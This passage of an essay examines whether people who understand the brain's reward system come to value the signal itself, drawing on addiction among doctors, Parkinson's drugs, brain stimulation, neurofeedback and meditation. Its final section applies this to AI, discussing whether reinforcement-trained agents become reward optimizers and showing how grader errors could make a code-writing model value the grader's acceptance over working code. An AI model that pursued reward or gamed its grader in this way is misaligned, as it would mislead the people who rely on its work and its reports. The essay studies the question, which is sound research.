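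Nurses die of overdoses at about twice the usual rate but are not clearly more likely to die from alcohol, which anyone can buy. Olfson and colleagues suggest that access to controlled medicines explains the difference. That explanation fits nurses, but social workers and counsellors have the highest overdose risk and rarely handle such medicines. Some of them may have chosen the work after their own addiction, in which case drug use led to the job.

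Physicians have the most training in pharmacology of any group in the table and the lowest estimated risk of overdose. Too few of them died for us to say that their risk is below average. Still, if knowledge of the mechanism were a strong reason to take drugs, we would not expect their estimated risk to be the lowest.

Merlo and Gold doubt that access to drugs fully explains addiction. They write that hospitals tightened their control of drugs without reducing opioid abuse, and that pharmacists and soldiers in combat zones have similar access but lower rates of addiction. Their source for the second point is a private communication from a government official, and the best-known study of soldiers contradicts it. The sociologist Lee Robins found that about a fifth of American enlisted men in Vietnam, where heroin was cheap and easy to get, had become addicted to opiates there.

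Merlo and Gold suggest that surgical patients breathe out traces of fentanyl and other drugs, and that these traces gradually make staff more sensitive to the drugs. Researchers have detected such traces in operating rooms, but nobody has shown that they are large enough to affect anyone's brain. If they were, some anaesthetists would come to want opioids without having decided to take any.

Stress is a popular explanation with mixed support. Merlo and Gold cite trainees who said they did not usually take drugs because of stress, except for benzodiazepines. In the 2015 survey, doctors with alcohol problems were more often burnt out and depressed, though the drinking could just as easily have caused the burnout. Doctors who worked longer hours were slightly less likely to have alcohol problems.

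Deaths also don't reliably show who was seeking pleasure. *Fatal drug overdoses in healthcare workers* (Algahtani, Gee and colleagues, 2025) examined coroners' reports on 58 deaths in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. At least 37 of the dead had taken drugs from work, and illegal drugs contributed to only three deaths. But coroners ruled 28 of the deaths suicides and 24 accidents. A nurse who uses her expertise and access to kill herself with a hospital anaesthetic isn't pursuing reward.

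The recorded rate is 2.2 per thousand a year among trainee anaesthetists and 0.75 among qualified ones, probably in large part because supervisors watch trainees more closely and so detect more cases. The gap could also mean that vulnerable people get into trouble early. But drug-related deaths, which do not depend on a supervisor noticing anything, occur at about the same rate in both groups, at 15.7 per 100,000 a year for trainees and 14.2 for qualified anaesthetists.

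### What doctors say they wanted

*Reasons for misuse of prescription medication among physicians undergoing monitoring* (2013) reports on group discussions with 55 doctors diagnosed with substance dependence. They gave five reasons for misusing prescription drugs: to manage physical pain, manage emotional distress, cope with stressful situations, enjoy themselves, and avoid withdrawal. Lisa Merlo, who led the research, told Physician's Weekly that many had started with medicines prescribed for chronic pain after an injury or surgery, and that many thought they should be able to handle their problems because they were doctors.

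In AORN's *A Drug Diverter Comes Clean*, an anaesthesia provider describes taking Vicodin, an opioid painkiller, during three months of recovery and physical therapy. The provider never felt alarmed, confident that they were managing the pain correctly. On the first day back at work, they had headaches, nausea and chills, and could not get through half a shift without a pill.

Dean Dabney surveyed 1,016 pharmacists, and Drug Topics' *Pharmacy culture condones R.Ph. self-medication* reports that 65 percent had worked with a colleague who condoned self-medication. Dabney concluded that pharmacists learn to see their expertise as permission to treat themselves.

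Knowledge can therefore lead to addiction, but in these accounts it does so by making the drug seem safe. These people mostly used their knowledge to relieve pain or distress, rather than to get more of the signal as the target view predicted, and none of the five reasons was about an event in the brain. The accounts probably understate pleasure as a motive, since a doctor whose licence is at risk may prefer to say that he was treating pain.

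Few people outside medicine had heard of propofol, a short-acting anaesthetic, before it killed Michael Jackson in 2009, but some medical workers take it for pleasure. *Fatal Administration of Propofol* counts 30 accidental deaths from the drug, 23 of them among medical workers who had been using it recreationally. A small dose can appeal even to people who don't know what they are taking. *Neurobiology of Propofol Addiction and Supportive Evidence* describes an experiment in which healthy volunteers received propofol and a placebo without knowing which was which, then chose one to have again. They chose propofol more often than chance would predict, and those who chose it did so because it felt pleasant.

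### How often people who try a drug become dependent

Nobody knows how many anaesthetists have tried fentanyl, so we can't tell what share of those who try it become dependent. If 2 percent of trainees had experimented with drugs, the recorded cases would be 43 percent of those who experimented, but if 10 percent had, the share would be less than 9 percent.

Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) used interviews conducted in 2001 and 2002 with adults from the general American population to estimate the chance that someone who uses a drug will ever become dependent on it.

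| Drug | Estimated share of users who become dependent | Time after first use by which half of these cases had appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 67.5% | 27 years |
| Alcohol | 22.7% | 13 years |
| Cocaine | 20.9% | 4 years |
| Cannabis | 8.9% | 5 years |

An American survey from the early 1990s found that 23 percent of people who had tried heroin had become dependent on it. Max Birge and colleagues (2018) found that 69 percent of people who try a cigarette go on to smoke daily, at least for a time, and Janni Leung and colleagues (2020) put dependence among cannabis users at 13 percent.

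About four in five people who use cocaine never become dependent, although they have felt its effects. If everyone had wanted the reward signal all along, we would expect more of them to pursue it after finding such a direct way to get it. Price, illegality and fear of addiction must deter some people, but that only shows that they care about other things more than the signal.

The intensity of the pleasure doesn't explain which drugs people become dependent on either. Few smokers would say that a cigarette feels better than cocaine, yet nicotine has by far the highest rate of dependence. Part of the reason must be that cigarettes are legal and let people carry on working. Repetition may also contribute. Someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day and takes ten puffs from each gets 200 small doses, and each dose is a chance for her brain to assign credit to the cigarette, the lighter or the coffee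 beside it. This fits the credit view if the drug keeps producing some prediction error after thousands of puffs.

### Neuroscientists who have used drugs

Three neuroscientists have written books about their own drug use, but only one of them clearly had expert knowledge when choosing to take drugs.

Carl Hart, who studies drugs at Columbia University, says in *Drug Use for Grown-Ups* (2021) that he regularly takes heroin and is not addicted. He takes it to relax after work, much as other people drink in the evening, and he values MDMA for the closeness he feels to his wife when they take it together. He defends this as part of his right to pursue happiness. On the evidence view, someone who knows that a drug is driving his reward system should trust the feeling less. Hart knows as much about this as almost anyone, and he still thinks the experiences are worth having. But he describes them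 in terms of relaxation and closeness, and gives no sign that he would want the dopamine without them.

Marc Lewis describes in *Memoirs of an Addicted Brain* (2011) how he began taking drugs as an unhappy teenager at boarding school. He went on to opioids, which gave him warmth and relief from depression, and he stole drugs to keep using. He stopped at about 30 and later became a neuroscientist. Judith Grisel, who wrote *Never Enough* (2019), started drinking at 13 and found that alcohol took away her unease. She used many other drugs before she stopped in her early twenties, and then went into neuroscience hoping to find a cure for addiction.

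Lewis and Grisel used drugs before they learned the neuroscience, so the knowledge cannot have caused their drug use. Their cases are better evidence of how the knowledge affects someone who has already had the experience. Both use the neuroscience to explain why they kept taking drugs that were ruining their lives, and neither concludes that they should have been pursuing the signal.

All three books may describe their authors' motives less accurately than they seem to. Berridge and Kringelbach warn that people's reports of pleasure can reflect their theories about how they ought to feel, and neuroscientists have more such theories than most people. Hart argues that society exaggerates the dangers of drugs, Grisel argues that the brain adapts to a drug until no amount is enough, and what each remembers of their own life fits their argument.

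### Wanting more and liking less

In their 1993 theory of incentive sensitization, Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed that addiction comes from sensitization of the dopamine system, which makes people want the drug, and anything associated with it, more and more. The pleasure does not grow along with the wanting, and may shrink as the body gets used to the drug.

In 2009 Berridge and several colleagues, led by the psychologist Jun Zhang, expressed the idea by adding one term to the prediction-error formula. In one version, the pull of a cue is

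pull = κr + γV(s′)

κ (kappa) is the current state of the dopamine system and is normally 1. Suppose a man has learned that a certain syringe means a dose worth r = 1, with no further reward after it. The pull of the syringe is 1 × 1 + 0 = 1. If sensitization raises κ to 3, the pull rises to 3, even though he has learned nothing new about the drug and it feels no better than before.

In 2013 Berridge and the neuroscientist Mike Robinson tested whether wanting can jump like this without new learning. They taught rats that a lever appeared just before a squirt of disgustingly salty water in the mouth, and the rats learned to keep away from the lever. Then the researchers gave the rats drugs that induced severe salt deficiency, which the animals had never experienced. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it, before they had tasted salt again. On the simplest version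 of the credit view, a cue gains value only when an unexpected reward arrives, so the view needs something like κ to explain this result.

According to the BBC, dopamine sensitization in rats can persist for half a lifetime, and a spoon or a street corner can set off an urge in a person who has been addicted. An anaesthetist who returns to work after treatment sees syringes of fentanyl every day. By contrast, most of the addicted soldiers whom Robins studied went home to places where they had never taken heroin. Only about 12 percent of them became addicted again within three years.

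There is some evidence of sensitization in people. Isabelle Boileau and colleagues (2006) gave ten healthy men three doses of amphetamine over five days. When the men took another dose a year later, brain scans showed that it released more dopamine than the first dose had. But scans of people addicted to cocaine usually show a smaller release than normal. Defenders of the theory reply that a scanner lacks the cues that set off cravings in daily life. This is plausible, because sensitized rats often react strongly only where they are used to getting the drug, but more evidence from people with an addiction is needed.

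If the theory is right, understanding it gives only limited protection. A pharmacologist who knows exactly what κ is can still have a high κ. Her knowledge might help her plan, for example by avoiding the street where she used to buy drugs, but the street would still stand out to her.

### Parkinson's patients on dopamine drugs

People with Parkinson's disease take drugs that act on the dopamine system without seeking pleasure from them. Some take levodopa, and others take dopamine agonists, which act directly on dopamine receptors. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) assessed 3,090 patients and found that 13.6 percent had a compulsion to gamble, shop, have sex or binge on food. The rate was 17.1 percent among patients taking an agonist and 6.9 percent among the others. Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues (2018) followed patients over time and estimated that about half of those who had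 ever taken an agonist developed such a problem within five years. The compulsions usually faded after patients stopped taking the agonist.

These patients took a drug that stimulated their reward system, but few became attached to the tablets. They wanted slot machines, shoes and sex. This is a problem for the target view, under which a person who finds a direct route to the signal should lose interest in indirect ones. The pattern fits incentive sensitization theory, since a stronger dopamine response makes nearby cues more attractive. It also fits the credit view. An agonist works steadily for hours, so no burst of reward follows taking a tablet, whereas a win on a slot machine is sudden and unexpected.

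A smaller group, perhaps 3 or 4 percent of patients, do come to want the medicine itself. They take far more levodopa than they need to move, and keep doing so although it causes violent involuntary movements. Levodopa starts to work within an hour or so and ends a period of stiffness and low mood, which may be why the brain associates it more strongly with relief. Andrew Evans and colleagues (2006) scanned patients like this and found that levodopa released more dopamine in the lower part of their striatum than it did in other patients. The amount released correlated with how much they said they wanted the drug, but not with how much they said they liked it. Some of these patients do get a high, but liking doesn't account for how much they take.

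### What the drug users were after

A person who keeps taking a drug might be after relief from withdrawal, the feeling, the drug itself or the neural event.

Relief from withdrawal explains much daily use, as it did for the anaesthesia provider who could not finish half a shift. It can't explain most relapses. The worst of opioid withdrawal is over within a couple of weeks, but Warner and colleagues found that trainees who relapsed typically did so 2.6 years after their drug problem was discovered. Some of those doctors may have been seeking relief from something else, such as depression.

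The feeling is the obvious motive for Hart and for the volunteers who chose propofol. It probably also helps explain why the trainees most often chose injected opioids, since opioids can increase liking as well as wanting. But these were also the easiest drugs to take home.

Some evidence suggests that users become attached to a particular drug. Among the qualified anaesthetists who relapsed, the substance used in the relapse was recorded in 54 cases, and all 54 involved something the person had misused before. If they had wanted the reward signal from any source, some of them should have switched. But people also go back to what they know how to get, and the substance was not recorded in the other 104 cases.

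There is little evidence that doctors who take drugs value the neural event itself. A doctor who wanted more dopamine in her brain, whatever it felt like, could prescribe herself levodopa. Merlo and Gold cite a study in which 87 percent of practising doctors had prescribed medicines for themselves. Yet levodopa is not among the substances that Warner and colleagues list for their trainees, which range from fentanyl to antihistamines. Healthy people feel little when they take levodopa, but that would not deter someone who valued the chemical. Someone who valued bursts of firing might still avoid it, because levodopa mostly raises the supply of dopamine and does not make the neurons fire in bursts.

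#### What they would give up

In Hart's laboratory experiments, crack cocaine users living on a hospital ward could choose between a dose and five dollars. They usually took a large dose but often preferred the money to a small one. When he offered 20 dollars, every participant took the money, and so did methamphetamine users in similar experiments. They knew they could buy drugs after they left the ward, so they may only have been putting off the next dose.

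Doctors in treatment give up the drug for much longer, because they have more to lose. *Five year outcomes in a cohort study of physicians* (McLellan, Skipper and colleagues, 2008) followed doctors in 16 American programmes that monitor them and can cause them to lose their licences. Of the 802 doctors whose outcomes were known, 155 failed the programme. The other 647 went back to work under monitoring, and over five years urine tests detected drug or alcohol misuse in only 126 of them (19 percent). Urine tests miss some drug use, and most people with an addiction don't have a doctor's salary to protect. But most of these doctors kept their medical careers, which someone with a strong wireheading drive would have sacrificed.

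### Cravings that people disown

Many of the doctors in those programmes must have craved a drug that they did not think worth taking. To decide whether they valued it, we have to separate cravings, which people feel whether or not they approve of them, from endorsed values, which they would choose on reflection and want to go on wanting. The philosopher David Lewis (1989) defined valuing something as desiring to desire it. On this definition, Frankfurt's unwilling addict does not value the drug, however much of it he takes.

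Some people who want to stop using opioids take naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors so that a dose of fentanyl has little or no effect. Someone who asks for it is choosing to stop her own reward signal from responding to the drug. Lisa Merlo and colleagues (2011) compared 22 anaesthetists who had returned to work after opioid addiction. One of the 11 who took naltrexone relapsed, compared with eight of the 11 who did not take it. The programme had made naltrexone compulsory, so taking it isn't evidence of what each doctor valued. But the study shows how someone who expects her craving to return could use naltrexone to keep to her considered judgement.

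Doctors under monitoring could lose their licences if they told the committee that the drug was wonderful. They have reason to disown a craving whether or not they mean it, so we can't assume that the judgement they express when calm is the real one. Ainslie also points out that people's preferences reverse as a reward comes closer. A doctor who swears off fentanyl on Sunday and steals some on Monday may have been sincere both times, and the timing alone doesn't tell us which judgement to favour. One reason to favour Sunday's is that she was then considering more of her life, including her patients and what happened after the last theft.

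A craving is poor evidence that someone values the reward signal. The cocaine users who pressed a button for doses they could not feel were responding to the drug, but they called it worthless. Hart comes closer to valuing the signal, since he endorses his drug use and plans for it, but he endorses it for the feeling and the company. To value the signal, someone would have to want it knowingly, apart from how it feels, and be content to go on wanting it.

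A person can also stop wishing to be free of a drug. William Halsted, one of the founders of modern surgery, began injecting himself with cocaine in the 1880s to test it as a local anaesthetic, some 70 years before anyone knew that dopamine carried signals in the brain. As Merlo and Gold recount, he became addicted, tried several times to quit, and developed a morphine habit when doctors prescribed it as a treatment. He took morphine every day until he died, while running one of the most admired surgical departments in the world. His friends thought he had recovered. We don't know whether he still wished he could stop.

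## Healthy people who can raise the signal without surgery

Researchers have studied healthy people who raise activity in the reward system without drugs or surgery, using ultrasound aimed through the skull, a live display of their own midbrain activity, or a kind of Buddhist meditation that produces intense joy. Their behavior can't be explained by withdrawal, which may be why a doctor keeps injecting fentanyl, or by illness, which may be why a patient asks for stronger brain stimulation.

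If healthy people can raise the signal without surgery, the target view predicts that they will use the method heavily. The credit view predicts that they will want it more as they try it, and the evidence view predicts that they will use it for the sake of something else.

### Ultrasound aimed at the nucleus accumbens

Focused ultrasound can pass through the skull and change the activity of a small region deep in the brain, sometimes for hours. In *Non-invasive ultrasonic neuromodulation of the human nucleus accumbens impacts reward sensitivity*, Yaakub, Eraifej and colleagues (2025) tried this on 26 healthy adults. Each person had three stimulation sessions at least a week apart. In one session, the researchers aimed 80 seconds of pulses at the left nucleus accumbens. In another, they aimed at the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region further forward that also takes part in decisions.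 In the remaining session, they left the device off and played a recording of the sound it makes.

About 15 minutes later, the volunteers played a game in a scanner. On each round they chose between two symbols and saw a tick for a reward or a cross for none. One symbol gave a tick 70 percent of the time and two others 30 percent, and every 25 rounds a different symbol became the most rewarding one. The ticks counted toward a bonus of up to £10.

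After stimulation of the accumbens, people were more likely to stay with a symbol that had just brought a reward. They learned faster from ticks but no faster from crosses. Both changes were about half a standard deviation compared with the sham session. Stimulating the other region had neither effect.

Learning faster from rewards can lead to worse choices in a game with so much luck. Suppose a player values the good symbol at 0.6 and a bad one at 0.3, and the bad one happens to give a reward. If she corrects her estimate by 0.3 of the error, the bad symbol's value rises to 0.3 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.51, and she goes back to the good symbol. If she corrects by 0.5, it rises to 0.65, and she stays with the bad one. These learning rates are invented, but the volunteers did make this mistake. After accumbens stimulation, but not after the other two sessions, they tended to repeat a bad choice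 that had just been rewarded, even when the good symbol was on the screen.

The stimulation therefore changed how much people learned about the symbols from each reward, whereas Heath's button may have delivered a reward directly. The extra value also became attached to the symbols, as the credit view predicts. The volunteers were looking at the symbols when the ticks appeared, and the ultrasound had been off for at least ten minutes by then, so they had no reason to become attached to the device.

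#### Whether anyone enjoyed it

When asked at the end of the study, the volunteers said they had felt no difference between the sessions and had not suspected that one was a sham. Their answers to questionnaires about unwanted effects, given on the day of each session and the day after, were similar whether or not the ultrasound had been on. The published results include no ratings of pleasure and do not mention anyone asking for more. The volunteers would probably have mentioned a strong pleasure anyway, but a slight lift in mood could have gone unnoticed. They kept coming back, but the £110 they received may have been part of the reason.

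This is close to the last of the four choices we gave the woman who likes sweets, a burst in her dopamine neurons that she cannot feel. Yaakub and colleagues could have told each volunteer afterwards which session had reached the accumbens, and offered to repeat either that session or the sham for a small fee. If someone paid for the real session and did not care about doing better at games, we would have good reason to think they valued the neural event. No one appears to have made this offer.

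The scanner measured blood oxygen, which rises when a region is more active, rather than dopamine. The accumbens responded more strongly when people chose a symbol they expected to bring a reward, but its response to the reward itself was no stronger than after the sham. So the evidence is for a change in anticipation, which is not quite the event in question, and we do not know what the dopamine neurons were doing.

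The researchers gave the same game to three women who had electrodes in the accumbens as a treatment for anorexia. Switching the current on made them respond less to rewards, the opposite of what the ultrasound did. Yaakub and colleagues think the most likely reason is that their ultrasound pattern excites the region, while rapid electrical pulses act more like a lesion. The women's illness could also have contributed to the difference, since with the current off they were more sensitive to reward than the healthy volunteers. Whatever the reason, a current in the accumbens can make someone happy without increasing the reward signal, so the extra current that some of the patients described earlier asked for may have reduced their signal.

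Ultrasound may also weaken wants. In *Non-invasive suppression of the human nucleus accumbens (NAc) with transcranial focused ultrasound*, Peng, Connolly and colleagues (2024) used it to try to quiet the accumbens in ten healthy adults. *Focused ultrasound neuromodulation for psychiatric disorders* describes four people in treatment for addiction who craved drugs less after accumbens ultrasound, though no separate group received only sham ultrasound.

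Self-selection only slightly weakens the finding about learning, because Yaakub and colleagues compared each participant with themselves, but it weakens any conclusion about desire more. They excluded people with a current psychiatric diagnosis, so the sample probably contained few of the people most likely to want another session.

A new trial has the same limitation, because its registered outcomes include no scale for pleasure or wanting. ISRCTN (2026), a register of clinical trials, lists the study, for which a different team at Uppsala University is recruiting 29 healthy adults until the end of December 2026. It excludes anyone who has been dependent on alcohol or drugs. The team will stimulate the accumbens on both sides of the brain and compare this with a sham and with ultrasound aimed at the brain's fluid-filled ventricles. They will measure brain waves, pupil size and learning from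 rewards.

After each session, however, the Uppsala volunteers will guess which kind of stimulation they had and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. If they can tell accumbens stimulation from ventricle stimulation, then stimulating the accumbens probably feels like something. With one more question, the team could find out whether the volunteers liked it.

### Watching one's own midbrain

Neurofeedback gives people more control than ultrasound does. A person lies in a scanner and watches a display that rises and falls with the activity of a chosen part of her brain, then tries different thoughts to see which ones move it. Several teams have done this with the ventral tegmental area, a small part of the midbrain that contains many of the brain's dopamine neurons.

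In *Cognitive Neurostimulation*, MacInnes, Dickerson and colleagues asked people to make themselves feel motivated. Participants tried for 20 seconds at a time, using whatever thoughts they liked, according to Duke Today's *Self-Motivation Can Help Tune Your Brain* (2016). At first they could not reliably raise the area's activity. Then some of them saw it displayed as a thermometer and learned which thoughts worked. Some imagined a coach or their parents encouraging them, and others being rewarded for their efforts. They could still raise the activity after the researchers took the thermometer away, whereas people who had seen false feedback, or none, could not raise it consistently.

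In Scientific American's *Training the Brain's Motivation Center*, a colleague of the researchers describes taking part. Telling herself "I can do this!" and thinking about winning $1,000,000 hardly moved the bar, but it shot up when she pictured herself running a race in front of a cheering crowd. She was surprised by how poorly the activity matched what people find motivating. MacInnes told her that the activation might not come with any clear feeling.

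The runner in the scanner could raise the neural signal only by imagining something she would enjoy, so the method worked only if she went on caring about things like races. A person with an electrode can skip the race and raise the signal by pressing a button.

#### How large the effect is

*Neurofeedback-mediated self-regulation of the dopaminergic midbrain* (2013) reports an earlier experiment in which people imagined rewarding scenes. Fifteen saw true feedback, and 17 saw feedback that moved opposite to the signal. Both groups could raise the signal somewhat before receiving feedback, but only the group that saw true feedback improved its control.

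Later results are less encouraging. *Analysis of individual differences in neurofeedback training illuminates successful self-regulation* (Hellrung, Kirschner and colleagues, 2022) combined data from 59 people in two experiments and compared how well each person could raise the midbrain signal without a display before and after training. The average change was close to zero, at 0.01 and −0.02 in the two groups with true feedback and −0.05 in the group with inverted feedback. Individuals differed a great deal, and those who improved most during true feedback tended to keep the most improvement afterwards. So some people may learn to raise the signal without a display, but the typical person does not seem to.

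*Upregulation of Reward Mesolimbic Activity via fMRI-Neurofeedback Improves Vaccination Efficiency in Humans* (Lubianiker, Koren and colleagues, 2024) tested whether activity in the reward system strengthens the response to a hepatitis B vaccine. Participants who trained had more practice, over three or four visits. Of the 85 healthy adults, 34 received feedback from the midbrain and accumbens, 34 received feedback from unrelated brain networks, and 17 had no training. After each attempt, those in training saw a score from 1 to 10 and a smiley face.

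Midbrain activity rose over the visits in both feedback groups, and the group trained on the reward system did not do significantly better than the other. By the last visit, it had a small advantage of about 0.3 standard deviations in the accumbens. Lubianiker and colleagues point out that neurofeedback is a way of learning from rewards. People who hope for a good score may activate their midbrain whatever the score measures, so it is hard to attribute the rise to deliberate control of the reward system.

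The volunteers also classified the thoughts they had used. High midbrain activity was weakly associated with looking forward to something. High activity in the accumbens was associated with love, other people and calm. According to Scientific American's *Brain training may boost immune response to vaccines*, focusing on happiness or pleasure more broadly did not raise midbrain activity in the same way. We would expect this if dopamine has more to do with wanting than with liking.

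Looking forward to something that never arrives may not raise the signal for long either. By the prediction-error formula, an imagined victory should lose value each time no medal follows. If the image starts out worth 1 to a runner, γ is 0.9 and each missing medal halves the image's value, the positive error it causes falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and then to 0.225. Daydreams do not lose their appeal this quickly, perhaps because they are pleasant in themselves or because the brain does not expect a medal from one. But if anything like this happens, a person who relied on imagined victories would need a real one from time to time.

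A higher bar on the thermometer display could mean more dopamine bursts, or a steady rise in activity that involves no prediction errors. The scanner cannot distinguish the two because it takes a reading every second or two and follows slow changes in blood oxygen, so it cannot pick out single bursts. The midbrain also contains other kinds of neurons, which may contribute to the reading.

#### Whether people went on doing it

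According to Duke Today, the team had not yet tested whether the training changed anyone's behaviour. No published account appears to describe volunteers who kept practising at home because they wanted more of the signal. The colleague who took part said it had been fun. She thought she might picture winning a race to motivate herself to go to the grocery store when she was not in the mood for errands. She would then be using the signal to get the shopping done, which is what the evidence view predicts and nearly the reverse of wireheading.

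She is one person, and she worked with the researchers. The volunteers in the vaccine study all wanted the vaccine and earned about $15 an hour, so they had other reasons to take part. Five more people dropped out for personal reasons after their first visit, but that visit included little or no feedback, so we cannot say that they tried the signal and lost interest.

Many of the volunteers also did not know what they were raising. Lubianiker and colleagues hid from them which brain regions the score came from, and MacInnes's team explained the purpose of their study only at the end. Researchers could best look for a drive toward the signal just after that explanation, when people know what they were raising and have a method that worked ten minutes earlier. They could ask these people to keep a diary for a month. CenterWatch's *MRI Neurofeedback and Brain Circuits Related to Motivation in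 Healthy Participants* lists a midbrain feedback trial with 190 people, due to finish in September 2026, which would be large enough to detect a habit that only one person in fifty develops.

The skill may be linked to less craving. *Co-Boost*, the plan for a trial of a treatment for cocaine addiction, mentions a pilot study in which regular cocaine users who were better at activating the midbrain with thoughts unrelated to drugs also craved cocaine less. However, heavier cocaine use may have damaged the ability, rather than the ability protecting users from craving.

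### Absorption meditation

Buddhists have practised eight meditations called jhanas for more than 2,000 years. The meditator concentrates, often on the breath, until awareness of the surroundings fades. The first three jhanas bring great joy, and the later ones are calmer. Someone who has mastered them can apparently produce bliss at will, for free and without equipment. This makes the jhanas the closest thing to a wireheading device available to healthy people.

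*Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation* (Hagerty, Isaacs and colleagues, 2013) reports brain scans of a 53-year-old man with about 6,000 hours of meditation practice. He compared the first jhana to continuous multiple orgasms, and his head moved too much during it to be scanned. He said the second was like "opening a birthday gift and getting exactly what you most wished for". He could move from one jhana to another in 5 to 20 seconds.

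Activity in the meditator's nucleus accumbens rose steeply in the second jhana. The researchers checked whether he might be causing this rise indirectly, by rocking slightly or remembering a happy scene. Activity in the brain areas for movement, sight and hearing fell, which counts against both explanations. The researchers suggest that close attention to the breath might work as a series of tiny tasks, each of which succeeds and brings a small reward.

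The rise was moderate, although he described extreme joy. Hagerty and colleagues suggest that a modest reward signal feels intense when most other brain activity has died down. In the third jhana, which is supposed to be as joyful as the second, activity in his accumbens was back near its resting level, and by the fifth it had fallen below that level. If the scan is right, the joy outlasted the signal. He went on to the later jhanas, though a man who valued activity in his accumbens should have stayed in the second. But he had agreed to follow the usual sequence for the experiment and had presumably not seen his own scans.

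These measurements are no more direct than those from the ultrasound and neurofeedback studies. The scanner could not distinguish dopamine from the brain's own opioids, which act in almost the same place and can increase liking. The man always went through the states in the same order, so a gradual drift in the readings could look like a difference between jhanas, and one distraction could have spoiled the readings for a whole state. *Within‐subject reliability of brain networks during advanced meditation* reports a more thorough study of another expert, who meditated during 27 scans over five days. Several large brain networks responded consistently across scans. This consistency makes it more plausible that jhanas are distinct and repeatable states, but it does not confirm what happened in the first man's accumbens.

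#### Craving, satiety and stopping

Practitioners' reports about craving are mostly second-hand. Hagerty and colleagues write that jhana meditators describe "negative tolerance", meaning that over the years they reach the same state faster and with less effort, whereas drug users typically need larger doses. Hagerty and colleagues also say that no one has reported withdrawal symptoms after stopping. The drop in the man's accumbens signal by the fifth jhana might reflect short-term tolerance or a brain running low on neurotransmitters, which would give a meditator a physical reason to stop for the day. The man does not seem to have said that he felt he had had enough.

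He had practised for 6,000 hours over 17 years, which is about 58 minutes a day, including retreats. We do not know how much of that time he spent in the joyful states, or whether he practised more once he had mastered them. But he averaged only about an hour a day with a method that he said felt better than most things people do for pleasure, whereas the woman with the dial stimulated herself all day at her worst. That is hard to reconcile with the target view unless something else limited him. It fits a weak drive toward the feeling, or no drive beyond an interest in meditation.

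*The Human Default Consciousness and Its Disruption*, a study of the brain waves of experienced meditators, reports that many of them see jhana as a way to develop equanimity before seeking insight. Not all of them cared much about mastering the finer differences between the jhanas, and they had busy lives. None would have claimed complete mastery, so we can't assume that they could all produce bliss at will and chose not to. Still, people who see joy as a stage on the way to something else have a reason to leave it.

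The credit view can explain the lack of craving. A drug may force a prediction error with every dose, but the meditator's joy comes from inside an ordinary learning system. He can come to expect it, and then it no longer makes the practice more attractive each time. The method may also protect him, because if the joy depends on attending to the breath, thinking about how much he wants it distracts him from what produces it. Butler similarly thought that people who aim only at their own happiness tend to miss it.

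Hagerty and colleagues were nevertheless uneasy about making the skill easier to learn. They argue that animals good at stimulating their own reward systems would have neglected food and danger and died out. They add that a meditation could do similar harm if it took away people's desire to get an education or work for long-term goals, though they do not describe any meditator who lost that desire. They would rather people regulate the reward system than simply stimulate it.

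We might not hear about a meditator who had come to value the signal itself. As far as the researchers knew, their subject was the only person in the United States with the necessary training who was willing to be scanned. Few people put thousands of hours into a religious practice, and those who do may have been unusually patient, or unusually free of cravings, before they began. These studies also miss anyone who gave up along the way and anyone who liked the second jhana too much to leave it for a laboratory visit.

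## Where the comparison with trained AI agents holds and where it fails

Alex Turner thinks most people refuse to wirehead because they already care about other things, and he expects AI agents trained by reinforcement to refuse for the same reason. He imagines an agent whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a trash can. Each press strengthens whatever processing led to it, and that processing was about trash and cans. Later the agent works out that the button changes it. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, since thinking about the button has never led to a reward.

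He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can't have both. He says that some people value reward for its own sake strongly, though not exclusively, and that many seem to value it weakly. He considers this the best remaining evidence that training could produce agents that value reward in this way. He concludes that such agents are possible but not the default, and he expects intelligent agents to have a weak drive toward reward alongside stronger drives toward other things.

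### How much the human precedent can tell us

Critics reply that the analogy is weak evidence, because human brains do much more than seek reward. People want their children to do well and are afraid of death, and neither concern seems to be learned from an internal reward. If evolution built these concerns in directly, we can infer little from them about a program that learns only from its reward. One critic takes his own lack of interest in cocaine as a sign that reinforcement learning does not fully explain people.

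Steven Byrnes draws the opposite conclusion from the same lack of interest. He thinks reinforcement learning correctly describes much of what the brain does, so people who don't want cocaine show that a reinforcement learner need not want it. He accepts that the brain also has reflexes that nobody learns by trial and error, such as vomiting, but he thinks evolution often works through reward. For example, people are born with a fear of heights, and learning turns that fear into flexible ways of staying away from cliffs.

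The critics' objection weakens the analogy both for people who refuse to wirehead and for those who accept. If inborn drives help explain why most people refuse, other inborn features, such as felt pleasure, may help explain why some accept. The human cases can show that a learner may understand its own reward and still care mainly about other things, but not how often training a program would have that result.

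Turner also uses evolution to answer the more general argument that training must produce agents that pursue reward because it selects agents for getting reward. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet it did not produce people who want that above all else. He adds that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours agents that seek reward, agents that seek the goal and agents that seek red things. This refutes the general argument but does not establish which of the three agents training would produce.

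### What the learner already knows

People form most of their values before they learn how reward works, and on the credit view this order protects them from coming to value the reward signal itself. In 2022 Turner thought AI agents would learn in a similar order. He asked why an agent early in training should expect putting trash away to lead to reward, any more than it should expect it to turn the wall blue.

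In 2025 Turner added a correction, saying he had not understood that a language model could have thoughts about reward from the start of reinforcement training. Before that training, developers train the model to predict enormous amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. The text includes textbooks on reinforcement learning and discussions of how companies score their models. Turner now says that training on human feedback may well reinforce thoughts about reward, and that experiments have to settle the question.

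This difference makes a language model more likely than a person to end up valuing reward, because the model learns about reward before it receives any, whereas people are protected by learning about it later. But the same texts also describe people who care about their work, their friends and honesty, so the model begins reinforcement training with concepts of many other things worth wanting. Pretraining does not make reward the most prominent of these concepts.

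The order also matters less if the reward is unreliable. A critic of Turner argued that an agent would learn to want the task instead of the reward only if the two coincided almost perfectly in practice. The Rescorla–Wagner rule shows why. Suppose a program called the grader scores the answers of a model that writes code, and the model already gives "the code works" a value of 1 and "the grader accepts it" a value of 0. As long as the grader always accepts working code, the reward of 1 is no surprise and neither value changes. Now suppose the grader makes two mistakes. It accepts a broken program, so the value of "the grader accepts it" rises by 0.25 × (1 − 0) = 0.25. Then it rejects a working one, so the value of "the code works" changes by 0.25 × (0 − 1) = −0.25, to 0.75.

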